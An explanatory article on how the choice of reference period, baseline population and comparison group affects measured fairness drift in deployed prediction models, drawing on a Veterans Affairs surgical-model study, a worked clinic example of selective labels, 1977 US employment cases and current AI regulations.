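# Choosing the baseline population for judging fairness drift in AI systems

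## What fairness drift is and what it is measured against

Fairness drift is a change over time in how much a deployed AI system's performance differs between groups of people. Suppose a hospital installs a model that predicts which surgical patients will develop pneumonia, and checks at the start that it works about as well for women as for men. Five years later it may not, even if nobody has changed the model. Patients change, doctors change how they treat patients and what they record, and a new records system may give the model slightly different inputs. Statisticians call these changes dataset shift. When they affect one group more than another, the gap in the model's performance between the groups widens or narrows.

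*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) gave an early definition of fairness drift, "differential performance drift across subpopulations", and listed it among the problems for which hospitals had no agreed procedure. The habit of checking for bias once, before launch, extends well beyond hospitals. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the assumption that bias is static as common in machine learning but unrealistic wherever the data keep shifting.

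Anyone who says that a model has drifted needs a baseline to compare it with. In practice, this is a set of records about people who managed to reach a service, were tested, and had their results entered. Such records can leave out many people, and more from one group than from another. Comparing the model with them can show drift when the model works exactly as before, or miss real drift.

### The gap and its change

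Take two groups, A and B, and some measure of performance M, such as the share of true cases that a model catches. Write M_A(t) for the value of that measure in group A during period t. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups at one time:

G(t) = M_B(t) − M_A(t)

Fairness drift is the change in that gap since a reference period, which counts as time 0:

D(t) = G(t) − G(0)

If a model catches 80% of cases in A and 75% in B in its first year, the gap is −5 percentage points. If by the third year it catches 78% and 68%, the gap is −10 points and the drift is −5. The same number comes out if one takes B's change (−7) and subtracts A's (−2):

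D(t) = [M_B(t) − M_B(0)] − [M_A(t) − M_A(0)]

Under this definition, a model can get steadily worse for everybody without any fairness drift. A model that starts out badly unfair and stays exactly as unfair has no drift either. The gap between groups can also close because the better-served group gets worse predictions, which few people would consider an improvement.

The sign of the gap matters too. Many studies report only its size, so a change from +5 to −5 points looks like no change, even though the advantage has passed from one group to the other.

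Four measures come up often. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten people assigned a 10% risk go on to have the outcome.

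Calibration concerns the risk scores themselves, while the other measures depend on the threshold above which the model flags a case. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) ranks calibration among the first things to evaluate, because doctors who act on miscalibrated risks will systematically treat too many people or too few.

Each measure has its own fairness gap, and the gaps may not agree. Equal sensitivity across groups is called equal opportunity, and equal sensitivity and specificity across groups is called equalised odds. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats choosing between such standards as a policy choice, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. Some gaps are also built in from the start. If an outcome is rarer in one group and the model applies a single threshold to everyone, it will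 normally flag a smaller share of both the sick and the healthy people in that group.

### Three choices inside the word "baseline"

People use "baseline" to mean a time period, a set of people, or the group that other groups are compared with. Each is a separate choice, and writers who mention only "the baseline" usually make two of these choices unintentionally.

The reference period is the stretch of time used as the baseline. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor revalues homes every three years and leaves the values unchanged in between. Cheap homes there have long been assessed too high relative to their sale prices. Liu measured this with a slope, which falls further below zero the more cheap homes are over-assessed. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017. It then moved to −0.38 while assessed values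 stayed the same, because prices were rising much faster in the cheapest neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in those neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. A revaluation in 2020 raised the slope by only another 0.02. The county introduced a new machine-learning model in the southern suburbs in 2023, and Liu found no detectable effect on the slope. An analyst who took 2017 as the reference period would see assessments becoming fairer and might attribute this to the model, but would see no such improvement if the period began just before the model was introduced.

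The baseline population is the set of people whose data supply the reference values, or the weights if the analyst reweights anything. Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. Davis and colleagues tracked its "number needed to screen", which is the number of flagged patients for each true case, or the inverse of positive predictive value. The monthly median was 19 in the first year and 136 from February 2021, so positive predictive value had dropped from about 5% to below 1%. The number rose because the hospital had begun to run the model on a much broader range of patients. Among the original kind of patient it was still 22, so whether the model had deteriorated depended entirely on whose data went into the later figure.

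One remedy is to test every version of a model on the same people. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) used glucose-monitor data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to repeatedly retrain a model that predicts weeks with a high risk of severe high blood sugar. They tested each version on the next batch of patients and on a fixed tenth of the patients, whom they had set aside. Results on the fixed set change only when the model does, whereas next-batch results also reflect changes in the patients. However, the fixed set grows less like the current patients every year. In both tests, retraining on the latest batch alone produced larger gaps between groups than retraining on all the data so far or on a random sample of it.

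B can be compared with the group that has historically had the advantage, the group with the best results, or everybody together. Comparing it with everybody is not neutral, because larger groups count for more in the overall average. Suppose men make up 91% of patients and the model's accuracy is 10 points lower for women. Women are then 9.1 points below the average, while men are only 0.9 points above it, mainly because most of the patients are men. If the men's results change, the average changes too, which shows up as drift for women even if the women's own results stay the same.

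### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in the hospitals that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs nationwide for military veterans. They collected 1,739,666 surgical cases from 2013 to 2023 and trained three models on the 2013 cases, following the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons already use. The models predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation, without race or ethnicity as inputs. They then checked the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, separately for Black and White patients and for women and men.

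The study's reference period was 2013. Its baseline population was the fifth of that year's operations held back for testing, and its comparison groups were White patients and men.

At the start, sensitivity was 13.8 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model, while specificity was between 9 and 13 points higher for women in all three models. This pattern is expected with a single threshold, since women had fewer of these complications. The gaps between Black and White patients were much smaller. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, was 2.0 points higher for Black patients in the mortality model and 1.3 points higher in the pneumonia model.

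Some of these starting values are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.9-point gap runs from 1.4 to 34.4 points. A fifth of the 13,118 operations on women in 2013 is about 2,600, which would give about 60 pneumonia cases at the overall rate of 2.3%, and fewer in fact because women's rates were lower. All later drift in that gap is therefore measured from a value based on a few dozen women with pneumonia.

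Over the next ten years, the gaps moved in different directions. Davis and colleagues ran the original models alongside versions they recalibrated whenever a detector found that calibration had worsened in the patient population as a whole. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without rebuilding the model.

| Gap | Original 2013 models | Recalibrated models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
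| Women and men, accuracy, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable difference from the original |
| Women and men, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the original by the later years |
| Black and White patients, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened |
| Black and White patients, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |

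Over the decade, the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men grew while its calibration gap shrank, so whether it became less fair depends on the measure. The calibration gap shrank because calibration got worse for men and stayed the same for women. All three complications are uncommon, so nearly all predictions concern people who will not have them, and accuracy nearly equals specificity (80.8% and 81.0% for pneumonia in the 2013 test set). Because women began with the higher accuracy, the widening accuracy gap mostly means that men were getting relatively more false alarms. It shows little about whether the model was missing sick women.

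The accuracy gap between Black and White patients in the pneumonia model shows why the gap's sign is worth keeping. Accuracy fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, who had started 1.3 points ahead. The gap must therefore have closed and reversed before it could exceed its original size.

Updating the models had unintended side effects. Men account for 1,580,989 of the operations and women for 158,677, so recalibrating for the whole population mostly means recalibrating for men. In the pneumonia model, recalibration improved calibration more for men than for women, which reopened a gap that had been closing. The readmission model needed six recalibrations, more than either of the others. They restored its overall accuracy but left its sensitivity lower than at the start, probably because readmissions had become rarer (9.3% of cases in 2013, 7.3% in 2023), so recalibration lowered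 the predicted risks and fewer patients crossed the fixed threshold. In their discussion, Davis and colleagues credit updating with easing the accuracy gap between women and men in the pneumonia model, but their own statistical test found no such effect (P values of .73 to .75).

They rightly call the study exploratory. They judged trends by eye and by fitting straight lines, did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and had too few patients to follow any racial group other than Black and White. The study is still good evidence that fairness gaps change after deployment, that overall performance can decline while a gap stays the same, and that maintenance aimed at the average patient does not reliably control the gaps.

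### Who was in the Veterans Affairs baseline

The 2013 baseline contains veterans who had surgery in a VA hospital, but many veterans have surgery elsewhere. In *Payment Source Shift for Surgical Care Among Veterans*, Mehtsun, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined 54,754 inpatient operations in 2021 on people enrolled in both VA care and a private Medicare Advantage plan, a form of insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Only 18.8% took place in VA hospitals. Calculated from the paper's counts, the share was about 29% for Black veterans and 17% for White veterans. Operations on Black veterans in this group were therefore considerably more likely to appear in the VA's surgical data.

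The data can be missing outcomes as well as patients. Vaughan Sarrazin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals*, followed 108,265 patients aged 65 and over after surgery in VA hospitals between 2013 and 2019. Of those who returned to a hospital within 30 days, 20.7% went to one outside the VA. They needed Medicare claims to find most of these readmissions, while Davis and colleagues worked from the VA's own data warehouse. If the readmission model correctly flagged a patient who was then readmitted to a private hospital, the VA data could count that prediction as a false alarm.

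Selection might have roughly cancelled out of the drift if it had stayed constant over the decade, but it changed. *Health Care Access Expansions and Use of Veterans Affairs and Other Hospitals* found that veterans used VA hospitals less as their access to outside care expanded, and predicted that the 2018 MISSION Act would push the trend further. That law dates from the middle of the ten years that Davis and colleagues monitored. In *Timeliness of Colorectal Cancer Care in Veterans*, Bradley, Shroder and colleagues (2026) excluded everyone treated after 2018, partly because they feared selection bias from the law. Some of the fall in recorded readmissions could be readmissions that moved to other hospitals, and some of the drift could be a change in who was having surgery at the VA. The results still hold as a description of how the models performed on recorded VA surgery, but these possibilities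 limit what they can establish about veterans in general.

### A clinic where only the diagnoses change

A hypothetical clinic illustrates how much selection alone can affect measured fairness. Groups A and B each have 1,000 true cases of a disease every year, 500 severe and 500 mild. The clinic's model flags 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. In each group it catches 450 severe and 250 mild cases, or 700 out of 1,000, so true sensitivity is 70% in both and the true fairness gap is zero.

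The clinic, however, can calculate sensitivity only from cases that doctors have diagnosed. Doctors diagnose every case in group A. Members of group B have more trouble getting an appointment, so in year one doctors diagnose all 500 of the group's severe cases but only 100 of its mild ones. In year two access improves, and they diagnose 400 of the mild cases. Assume that within each level of severity the diagnosed patients resemble the undiagnosed, so the model flags the same proportion of both.

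| | Severe cases diagnosed | Mild cases diagnosed | Diagnosed cases that the model flagged | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both years | 500 | 500 | 450 + 250 = 700 | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| Group B, year one | 500 | 100 | 450 + 50 = 500 | 500/600 = 83% |
| Group B, year two | 500 | 400 | 450 + 200 = 650 | 650/900 = 72% |

A monitor would report that sensitivity in group B had fallen by 11 points in a year, although the model and the patients had not changed. Sensitivity in group A did not change, so the gap between the groups shrinks from +13.3 to +2.2 points, and the whole 11-point fall counts as fairness drift.

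Measured sensitivity in B falls because it is a weighted average, 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s), where s is the share of severe cases among those diagnosed. That share drops from five sixths in year one to five ninths in year two, and would be one half with complete diagnosis. Only the 0.9 and the 0.5 describe the model, and they stay the same throughout.

The year-one figure is misleading. It left out most of the patients for whom the model works worst, so it overstated the model's performance. The year-two figure is much closer to the true 70%, and the alarm goes off because the data got better. A monitor that tracked only the size of the gap would make the opposite mistake and report that the disparity had shrunk from 13 points to 2.

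Researchers call the underlying problem selective labels, meaning that true outcomes are known only for people whom an earlier decision tested, admitted or approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision rule tuned to shrink the disparity among accepted people can hide the disparity in the full population. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the 2017 assessed values stayed fixed while the housing market moved, and the change in fairness was real because it altered who was paying too much tax. In the clinic, only the set of diagnosed patients changed. D(t) is nonzero in both cases, so it cannot be used on its own to distinguish them.

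A significance test will not help either. The fall from 83% to 72% is about five standard errors, far more than chance would produce, and a larger clinic with the same pattern of diagnosis would get an even more statistically significant false alarm. A record of severity would help. In both years, sensitivity is 90% among B's severe cases and 50% among its mild cases. Standardisation and reweighting rely on this stability, but a clinic that recorded only "diagnosed" or "not diagnosed" could not detect it.

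## Deciding which population the verdict is about

The clinic's two sensitivity figures for group B, 83% and 72%, are correct for the cases that doctors diagnosed. They are misleading only if read as describing everyone in group B who has the disease. An analyst therefore has to name the target population, the people the verdict is meant to cover, before judging whether a baseline is good enough.

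### Seven candidates

The development data are the records developers used to build the model. Comparing against them shows whether the model still performs as well as it did during development. They leave out patients at other hospitals and everyone who fell ill later. They also give an inflated measure of performance, because the model will have picked up quirks of those records that do not recur elsewhere. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that performance often looks excellent in the development data and much worse in separate data, even from the same population. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for predicting muscle injuries in elite footballers whose c-index (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after correction for this inflation. If the inflation is larger for a group with few records,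 a monitor that uses the development data as its baseline will report fairness drift on the first day of use.

A validation set from the time of launch avoids this problem, because the developers did not train the model on it. The Veterans Affairs study, for example, held back a fifth of the 2013 operations. Such a set can show whether the model still performs as it did when the hospital decided to switch it on, but it leaves out the kinds of patient the hospital was not yet treating. If the set came from another hospital, it includes none of the patients from the hospital using the model, and any difference between the two hospitals will look like drift.

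Data from the first months of use come from the right hospital and records system, and cover the patients the model actually scored. They are a good baseline for catching faults that arise later, such as a broken data feed. However, using them as the baseline treats any unfairness in those months as normal, and they leave out people the service was failing to reach. When access improves, the arrival of those people counts as drift, as it did in the clinic. The analyst also has to decide whether to keep those months as the reference period or move the period forward.

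Another option is to start from the people now served and reweight the early results to match them. This shows whether today's kinds of patient get less equal predictions than the same kinds of patient got at the start. Drift then means a change in how well the model works for a given kind of patient, not a change in the mix of patients. This approach leaves out people who still cannot reach the service and those who have stopped using it. It also requires early results for every kind of patient now served. Vanderbilt had none for the newly included kinds of patient when it extended its suicide-risk model to a much broader range.

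"Everyone eligible" means everyone the service is for, whether or not they used it. For VA surgery, that would include enrolled veterans who had their operations elsewhere. This is the natural choice for an organisation responsible for all of them. It leaves out people the eligibility rules exclude, so a change in those rules can look like drift. Better access does not look like drift, because the newly diagnosed patients were already in the population. The drawback is that the analyst must estimate how the model would have performed for people it never scored.

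The general population of a city or country is wider still. It makes sense for a national screening programme, or when the eligibility rules or application process may be unfair. Otherwise it includes many people for whom nobody will ever want a prediction. In practice, it also leaves out anyone the census missed. If the analyst updates the population figures every year, ageing and migration can look like drift even when they have not affected the service. Census tables also rarely include details as useful as disease severity.

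Finally, an analyst can try to describe the population as it would be if both groups could reach care equally easily. This population differs from everyone eligible today because members of group B would see a doctor sooner, and doctors would catch some of the present severe cases while they were still mild. The mix of disease would change along with the number of diagnoses. This population omits nobody because of poor access, but it can't be observed. The analyst has to say whether only the waiting list is gone, or also the cost, the distance and the living conditions that make people ill. If the imagined mix is held fixed, only a change in how well the model works for a given kind of patient counts as drift.

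### The model or the service

An analyst who judges fairness across everyone eligible has to decide how to count the people the service never reaches. Suppose the undiagnosed members of group B never came to the clinic, so the model never scored them. The analyst can estimate how many the model would have flagged, or count them all as missed.

| How the clinic counts group B's cases | Gap in year one | Gap in year two | Fairness drift |
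|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cases only | +13.3 points | +2.2 points | −11.1 points |
| All 1,000 cases, as if the model had scored everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 cases, counting unreached people as missed | −20 points | −5 points | +15 points |

In the last row, the clinic catches 500 of group B's cases in year one and 650 in year two, against 700 in group A in both years. Depending on the baseline population, the same improvement in access appears as an 11-point fall, no change or a 15-point gain. The zero describes the model and is the right figure for deciding whether to retrain it. A health authority deciding whether its outreach is working needs the 15-point gain, which describes the whole service. The 11-point fall, which counts only diagnosed patients, is the easiest to compute but doesn't help with either decision.

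Whichever population the analyst picks, both measurements have to refer to it. Write G(t, P) for the fairness gap at time t in population P. If the reference values come from population P₀ and the later values from P₁, the difference between them has two parts:

G(t, P₁) − G(0, P₀) = [G(t, P₁) − G(0, P₁)] + [G(0, P₁) − G(0, P₀)]

The bracket containing t is fairness drift in P₁. The other bracket is the difference that already existed between the two populations at the start. Suppose P₀ has the mix of cases the clinic diagnosed in year one and P₁ has the mix it diagnosed in year two. The model did not change, so the drift is zero and the difference between the populations accounts for all 11.1 points.

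### Starting from the decision

Sperrin and colleagues use the term "targeted validation" for estimating how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. For them, a population is a group of individuals, such as adults with a particular disease, and a setting is the place of use, such as a hospital or a family doctor's surgery. They identify both before looking for suitable data, whereas researchers often do the reverse. They cite a review of COVID-19 models that judged 35 validation studies to be at high risk of bias because of the people or data used. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* cites another review, of cardiovascular models, in which 23 of 50 studies did not describe the population of intended use.

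T-MACS, a model that estimates whether emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, shows why the order matters. Its developers built and tested it in hospitals in Manchester. Their results are useful to a Manchester hospital but of limited value to a London hospital using the same model, because London patients may differ in age, in how common heart attacks are, or in how well the recorded symptoms predict them. A later test in Australia and New Zealand adds little evidence for using it in Britain. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "validated" without saying for whom, and the same applies to calling it "fair".

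They also point out that testing on new data is not always better. If a hospital supplied a large development dataset and plans to use the model on the same kind of patient, a careful internal test that corrects for overfitting may be more informative than a test elsewhere. Some mismatch in time will always remain, because hospitals use a model after testing it.

For fairness drift, the choice can go as follows:

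1. Write down the decision that the model informs. State when staff get the prediction, about whom, and what they do with it.
2. Identify who will act on the fairness verdict. A software company deciding whether to repair a model needs to know about the patients whom its customers score. A health authority needs to know about everyone it is supposed to serve.
3. Turn the target population into a rule that would sort any given person in or out. "Veterans" is too vague. "People enrolled in VA care who have an inpatient operation in any hospital during 2026" is a usable rule.
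4. Compare the available records with the rule, separately for each group. Among veterans who also had private Medicare Advantage plans, for example, the VA's records miss a larger share of the operations on White veterans than of those on Black veterans.
5. Apply the same rule to the reference period and to every later period. If the rule has to change, calculate the reference values again.
6. Record the choice and the reasons for it before looking at the results, because it is usually easy to find a population that makes the gap look better.

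Sperrin and colleagues call a mismatch between the people in the data and the intended population a "validation gap". An analyst can describe it in words, by comparing eligibility criteria and types of patient, or fit a "membership model" to predict which population a record came from. If that model does no better than chance, the two populations look alike on the characteristics it used, although they may still differ in unrecorded ways. If the mismatch is large, the analyst can reweight the data or narrow the claim. For example, "The model's gap between women and men grew among recorded VA operations" is narrower than a claim about veterans, and the data may well support it.

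A weakness of targeted validation for judging fairness is that it takes the intended population as given, and whoever defines that population may leave out the same people the data leaves out. If a hospital says its model is for "patients who attend the clinic", people who cannot get an appointment are missing from both the target population and the data, so the validation gap is zero by definition. Asking who will act on the verdict guards against this, because a body responsible for people outside the clinic cannot use a population that includes only those who attend.

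### The dispute over representative samples

Epidemiologists have long argued over whether the people in a study should be a representative sample of some population. In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued that they should not be when the study is scientific. They wrote that immunologists who experiment on hamsters deliberately choose very unrepresentative ones. In their view, scientists aim for general statements about nature, and a representative sample supports only statements about a particular place and time. They made an exception for opinion polls and public-health applications.

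The journal published several replies. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agreed about studies of causes, noting that doctors apply trial results to patients in other countries many years later and biologists apply findings about fruit-fly genetics to humans. But Elwood called representativeness "critical" for measuring how frequent something is. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, made a similar distinction. A Danish birth cohort had recruited only 60% of the people it invited, yet the associations found in it differed little from those in the population it came from. Nohr and Olsen still considered representative sampling appropriate for estimating how common a disease is.

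Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013), in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?*, disagreed more sharply. They described a large group of American volunteers in which heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke, which was surprising because alcohol raises blood pressure. Heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are probably healthier than most heavy drinkers, while moderate drinkers who volunteer may be fairly typical of moderate drinkers. Selection could therefore have created the difference by lowering the stroke risk observed in heavy drinkers more than in moderate drinkers.

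Even Rothman and colleagues accept a role for representative samples in describing a specific population, and they repeated this in their rebuttal. A fairness gap is such a description, because a measure such as sensitivity is a frequency. The case against representativeness therefore does not justify ignoring who is missing from a fairness baseline. The heavy drinkers are also a close parallel to the clinic's diagnosed cases in group B.

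Some of the argument against representative sampling carries over. The gap, M_B − M_A, does not depend on the size of either group, so each group's sample has to represent that group, but the combined sample need not match the hospital's proportions. In their rebuttal, Rothman and colleagues recommend oversampling groups that researchers have neglected, which is good advice for an audit. Suppose an auditor can examine 1,000 true cases, 91% of patients are men, and sensitivity is about 70% for both sexes. A proportional sample contains 90 women and gives the gap a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. With 500 women and 500 men, the standard error is 2.9 points.

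Nohr and Olsen's remark that representativeness is "time- and place-specific" applies here too. A perfect sample of patients from 2013 is suitable for testing how today's model would have treated them, but it may represent current patients poorly.

Explaining an alarm, unlike measuring a gap, requires answering a causal question. To find out whether a software update made predictions worse for women, an analyst can run the old and new versions on the same patients. These patients do not have to be representative, as long as they include the kinds of women the update affected. But the update's effect on the hospital's overall gap depends on how many of these women the hospital treats, so estimating that effect requires a representative or suitably weighted sample.

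Even a perfectly representative sample is not enough to determine whether a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups whose health or circumstances differ. In the clinic, suppose late treatment had left group B with 700 severe cases and 300 mild ones. If every case were diagnosed, sensitivity would be 78% in B and 70% in A, although the model treats severe and mild cases the same way in both groups. The 8-point gap accurately describes the population, but it reflects unequal disease severity, which an analyst might want to keep in the comparison or remove, depending on the decision.

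### Two employment cases from 1977

In American employment law, a discrimination claim often depends on comparing the people an employer hired with some wider population. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district in suburban St Louis, Missouri, of discriminating against Black teachers. In the two school years after Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination, began to cover public employers, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black.

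The government compared this with all teachers in St Louis County and the city of St Louis, which is legally separate from the county. In the 1970 census, 15.4% of them were Black. The district wanted to leave out the city, whose schools had a policy of trying to keep their teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%. The trial court had instead used the district's own pupils for the comparison, of whom just over 2% were Black.

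If an employer fills n posts without regard to race from a population in which a share p is Black, the expected number of Black hires is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The Court treated a shortfall of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious.

| Comparison population | Black share | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Position of the actual 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 | 1.9 standard deviations above |
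| Teachers in the county, without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 standard deviations below |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 standard deviations below |

The Court gave the expected numbers for the two populations of teachers and put the shortfalls at "less than two" and "more than six" standard deviations. The other figures can be calculated from its data. Depending on the baseline population, the same 15 teachers look like strong evidence of discrimination, weak evidence of it, or slightly more Black hiring than expected.

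The Court rejected the comparison with pupils because the relevant people were qualified teachers in the local labour market. It sent the case back to the trial court without choosing between 5.7% and 15.4%, and listed matters to investigate, including whether the city's policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and how far the city's Black teachers would prefer to work elsewhere. It added that the best figure might lie in between. Small differences could matter, because a comparison figure of 6.1% would put the district two standard deviations short, and 7.7% would put it three short. Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the government had already proved its case. He saw no reason to exclude the city from the comparison, since about a third of Hazelwood's new teachers had been living there.

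The reference period mattered as well. Black teachers made up only 1.8% of the district's whole staff in 1973–74, more than five standard deviations below even the 5.7% figure. But that staff included people the district hired before the law applied to it, so the Court held that the district must have the chance to show that its hiring since then was lawful.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case in which the people who had applied were a doubtful baseline. An Alabama law required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Dianne Rawlinson, whom the state had turned down for being too light, relied on national figures showing that the two requirements together would exclude 41.13% of American women and less than 1% of men. Alabama objected that she had no statistics on actual applicants.

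The Court accepted the national figures for two reasons. First, the requirement might already have filtered the applicants, because women who knew they didn't meet it could see that applying was pointless. Second, nobody had given a reason to think that people in Alabama differed much in height and weight from other Americans. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, makes the same point about discouraged applicants in its guidance on height and weight rules.

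Justice White (1977) disagreed in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, doubting that women who want to be prison guards resemble women in general. He wanted evidence that the requirements had kept some of them from applying. In *Hazelwood*, he joined the Court's opinion but would have preferred more attention to actual applicants, and he noted some evidence that the district had hired a higher percentage of its Black applicants than of its White ones. His objection is reasonable, but the gap in *Dothard* was very large. If interested women failed the requirements at only half the national rate, about 21% of them would still be excluded, compared with no more than 3.63% of men by the Court's own check.

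The same reasoning applies to an AI system that screens loan or job applications. If people don't apply because they expect the system to reject them, a baseline of applicants hides part of the system's effect, and the analyst needs a wider population. If they don't apply for unrelated reasons, including them can lead the analyst to blame the system for something it did not cause. Past policy can also shape the wider population, as in Hazelwood, where the city's hiring policy had affected the figure that the government wanted to use.

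### The populations that current rules name

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor uses historical data from real use of the tool, or test data if there is not enough history. The historical data covers only candidates the tool assessed, so it excludes people who never applied. The law sets no pass mark and does not require auditors to compare ratios from year to year.

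The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from what a medical device is for. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices test them on data that represent the "intended use population", examine results for subgroups, and consider plans for monitoring performance after sale. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in real use and detect drift.

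The European Union's AI Act also ties testing to intended use. Article 10 sets data rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect hiring, credit or medical care. The European Commission's online version, *Article 10* (2026), summarises these rules as requiring relevant and representative datasets that reflect the context of use. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires data to have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom providers intend the system to be used, and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. This is close to targeted validation. The requirement covers intended users whom a service has not yet reached, if the company's description of the intended use includes them.

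Article 10 does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone its high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance, and it dealt with quality management. Companies therefore still lack an agreed test of whether their data is representative enough.

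The Omnibus also inserted Article 4a, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. The article allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data in exceptional cases, subject to safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without data on ethnicity, for example, a provider could not calculate a fairness gap between ethnic groups.

Article 72 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers monitoring after launch. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, from the organisations that use it or from other sources, and to check that the system still meets requirements such as those in Article 10. It does not name a baseline population for measuring change. The Omnibus proposal included dropping a prescribed common monitoring plan to give providers more flexibility, according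 to a summary on the Austrian Parliament's website. In practice, much of the monitoring data will come from people the system has been used on. A company could test its model before launch on a good sample of everyone eligible, monitor it afterwards on those who got an appointment, and report the difference between the two populations as fairness drift.

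## How access to care shapes the records used as a baseline

A hospital's records come from the care it gives. A person with diabetes who never sees a doctor does not appear in them, and one who sees a doctor but never has a blood test may be recorded as not having diabetes. Six things usually have to happen before a sick person counts as a true case in a baseline, and any of them can happen less often in one group than in another.

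### From illness to labelled record

| Step | How groups can differ | What a failure can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Having cover | Insurance, eligibility, choice of hospitals | The person, or the care they get elsewhere |
| Seeking care | Cost, time off work, transport, nervousness | The person, or some of their visits |
| Being tested | How readily doctors order a test | The outcome label, and any predictor the test supplies |
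| Being diagnosed | How doctors read symptoms, how well devices work | The outcome label |
| Being coded | Number of visits, care split between hospitals | The outcome label, and diagnoses used as predictors |
| Passing the study's filter | Length and completeness of the record | The person |

Predictors are the facts the model uses to calculate a risk, such as earlier diagnoses and test results. The outcome label records whether the person had the condition. Missing people change the mix of cases, as happened in the clinic. Missing predictors may make the model predict less accurately for that person, in which case the resulting gap is real. If only the label is missing, the prediction may be good, but nobody can score it correctly.

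Insurance cover affects where people get care as well as whether they get it. *Bias in medical AI*, a review, notes that poorer patients are more likely to use several institutions, which may keep their records in different systems. To measure how much of a patient's care a single network records, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, linked the records of adults in a Florida research network to claims paid by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. On average, the network's records contained about 20% of a patient's encounters, even after the study excluded patients for whom they contained none. Where the records held less than a tenth of the encounters, they understated the Charlson index, a score for serious long-term illness, by 2.24 points, compared with 0.34 points where they held at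 least 80%. A model using the less complete records would underestimate how ill those patients are.

Rates of care-seeking and diagnosis also vary for reasons unrelated to insurance. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) reviews 116 studies of bias in medical records. It cites lower rates of cervical cancer screening among lesbian and gay patients than among bisexual and heterosexual patients at five American health centres. It also cites evidence that the same reading on a fingertip oxygen monitor can correspond to different true oxygen levels in Black patients than in others. In that case the predictor is recorded but wrong, and counting missing values will not detect the error.

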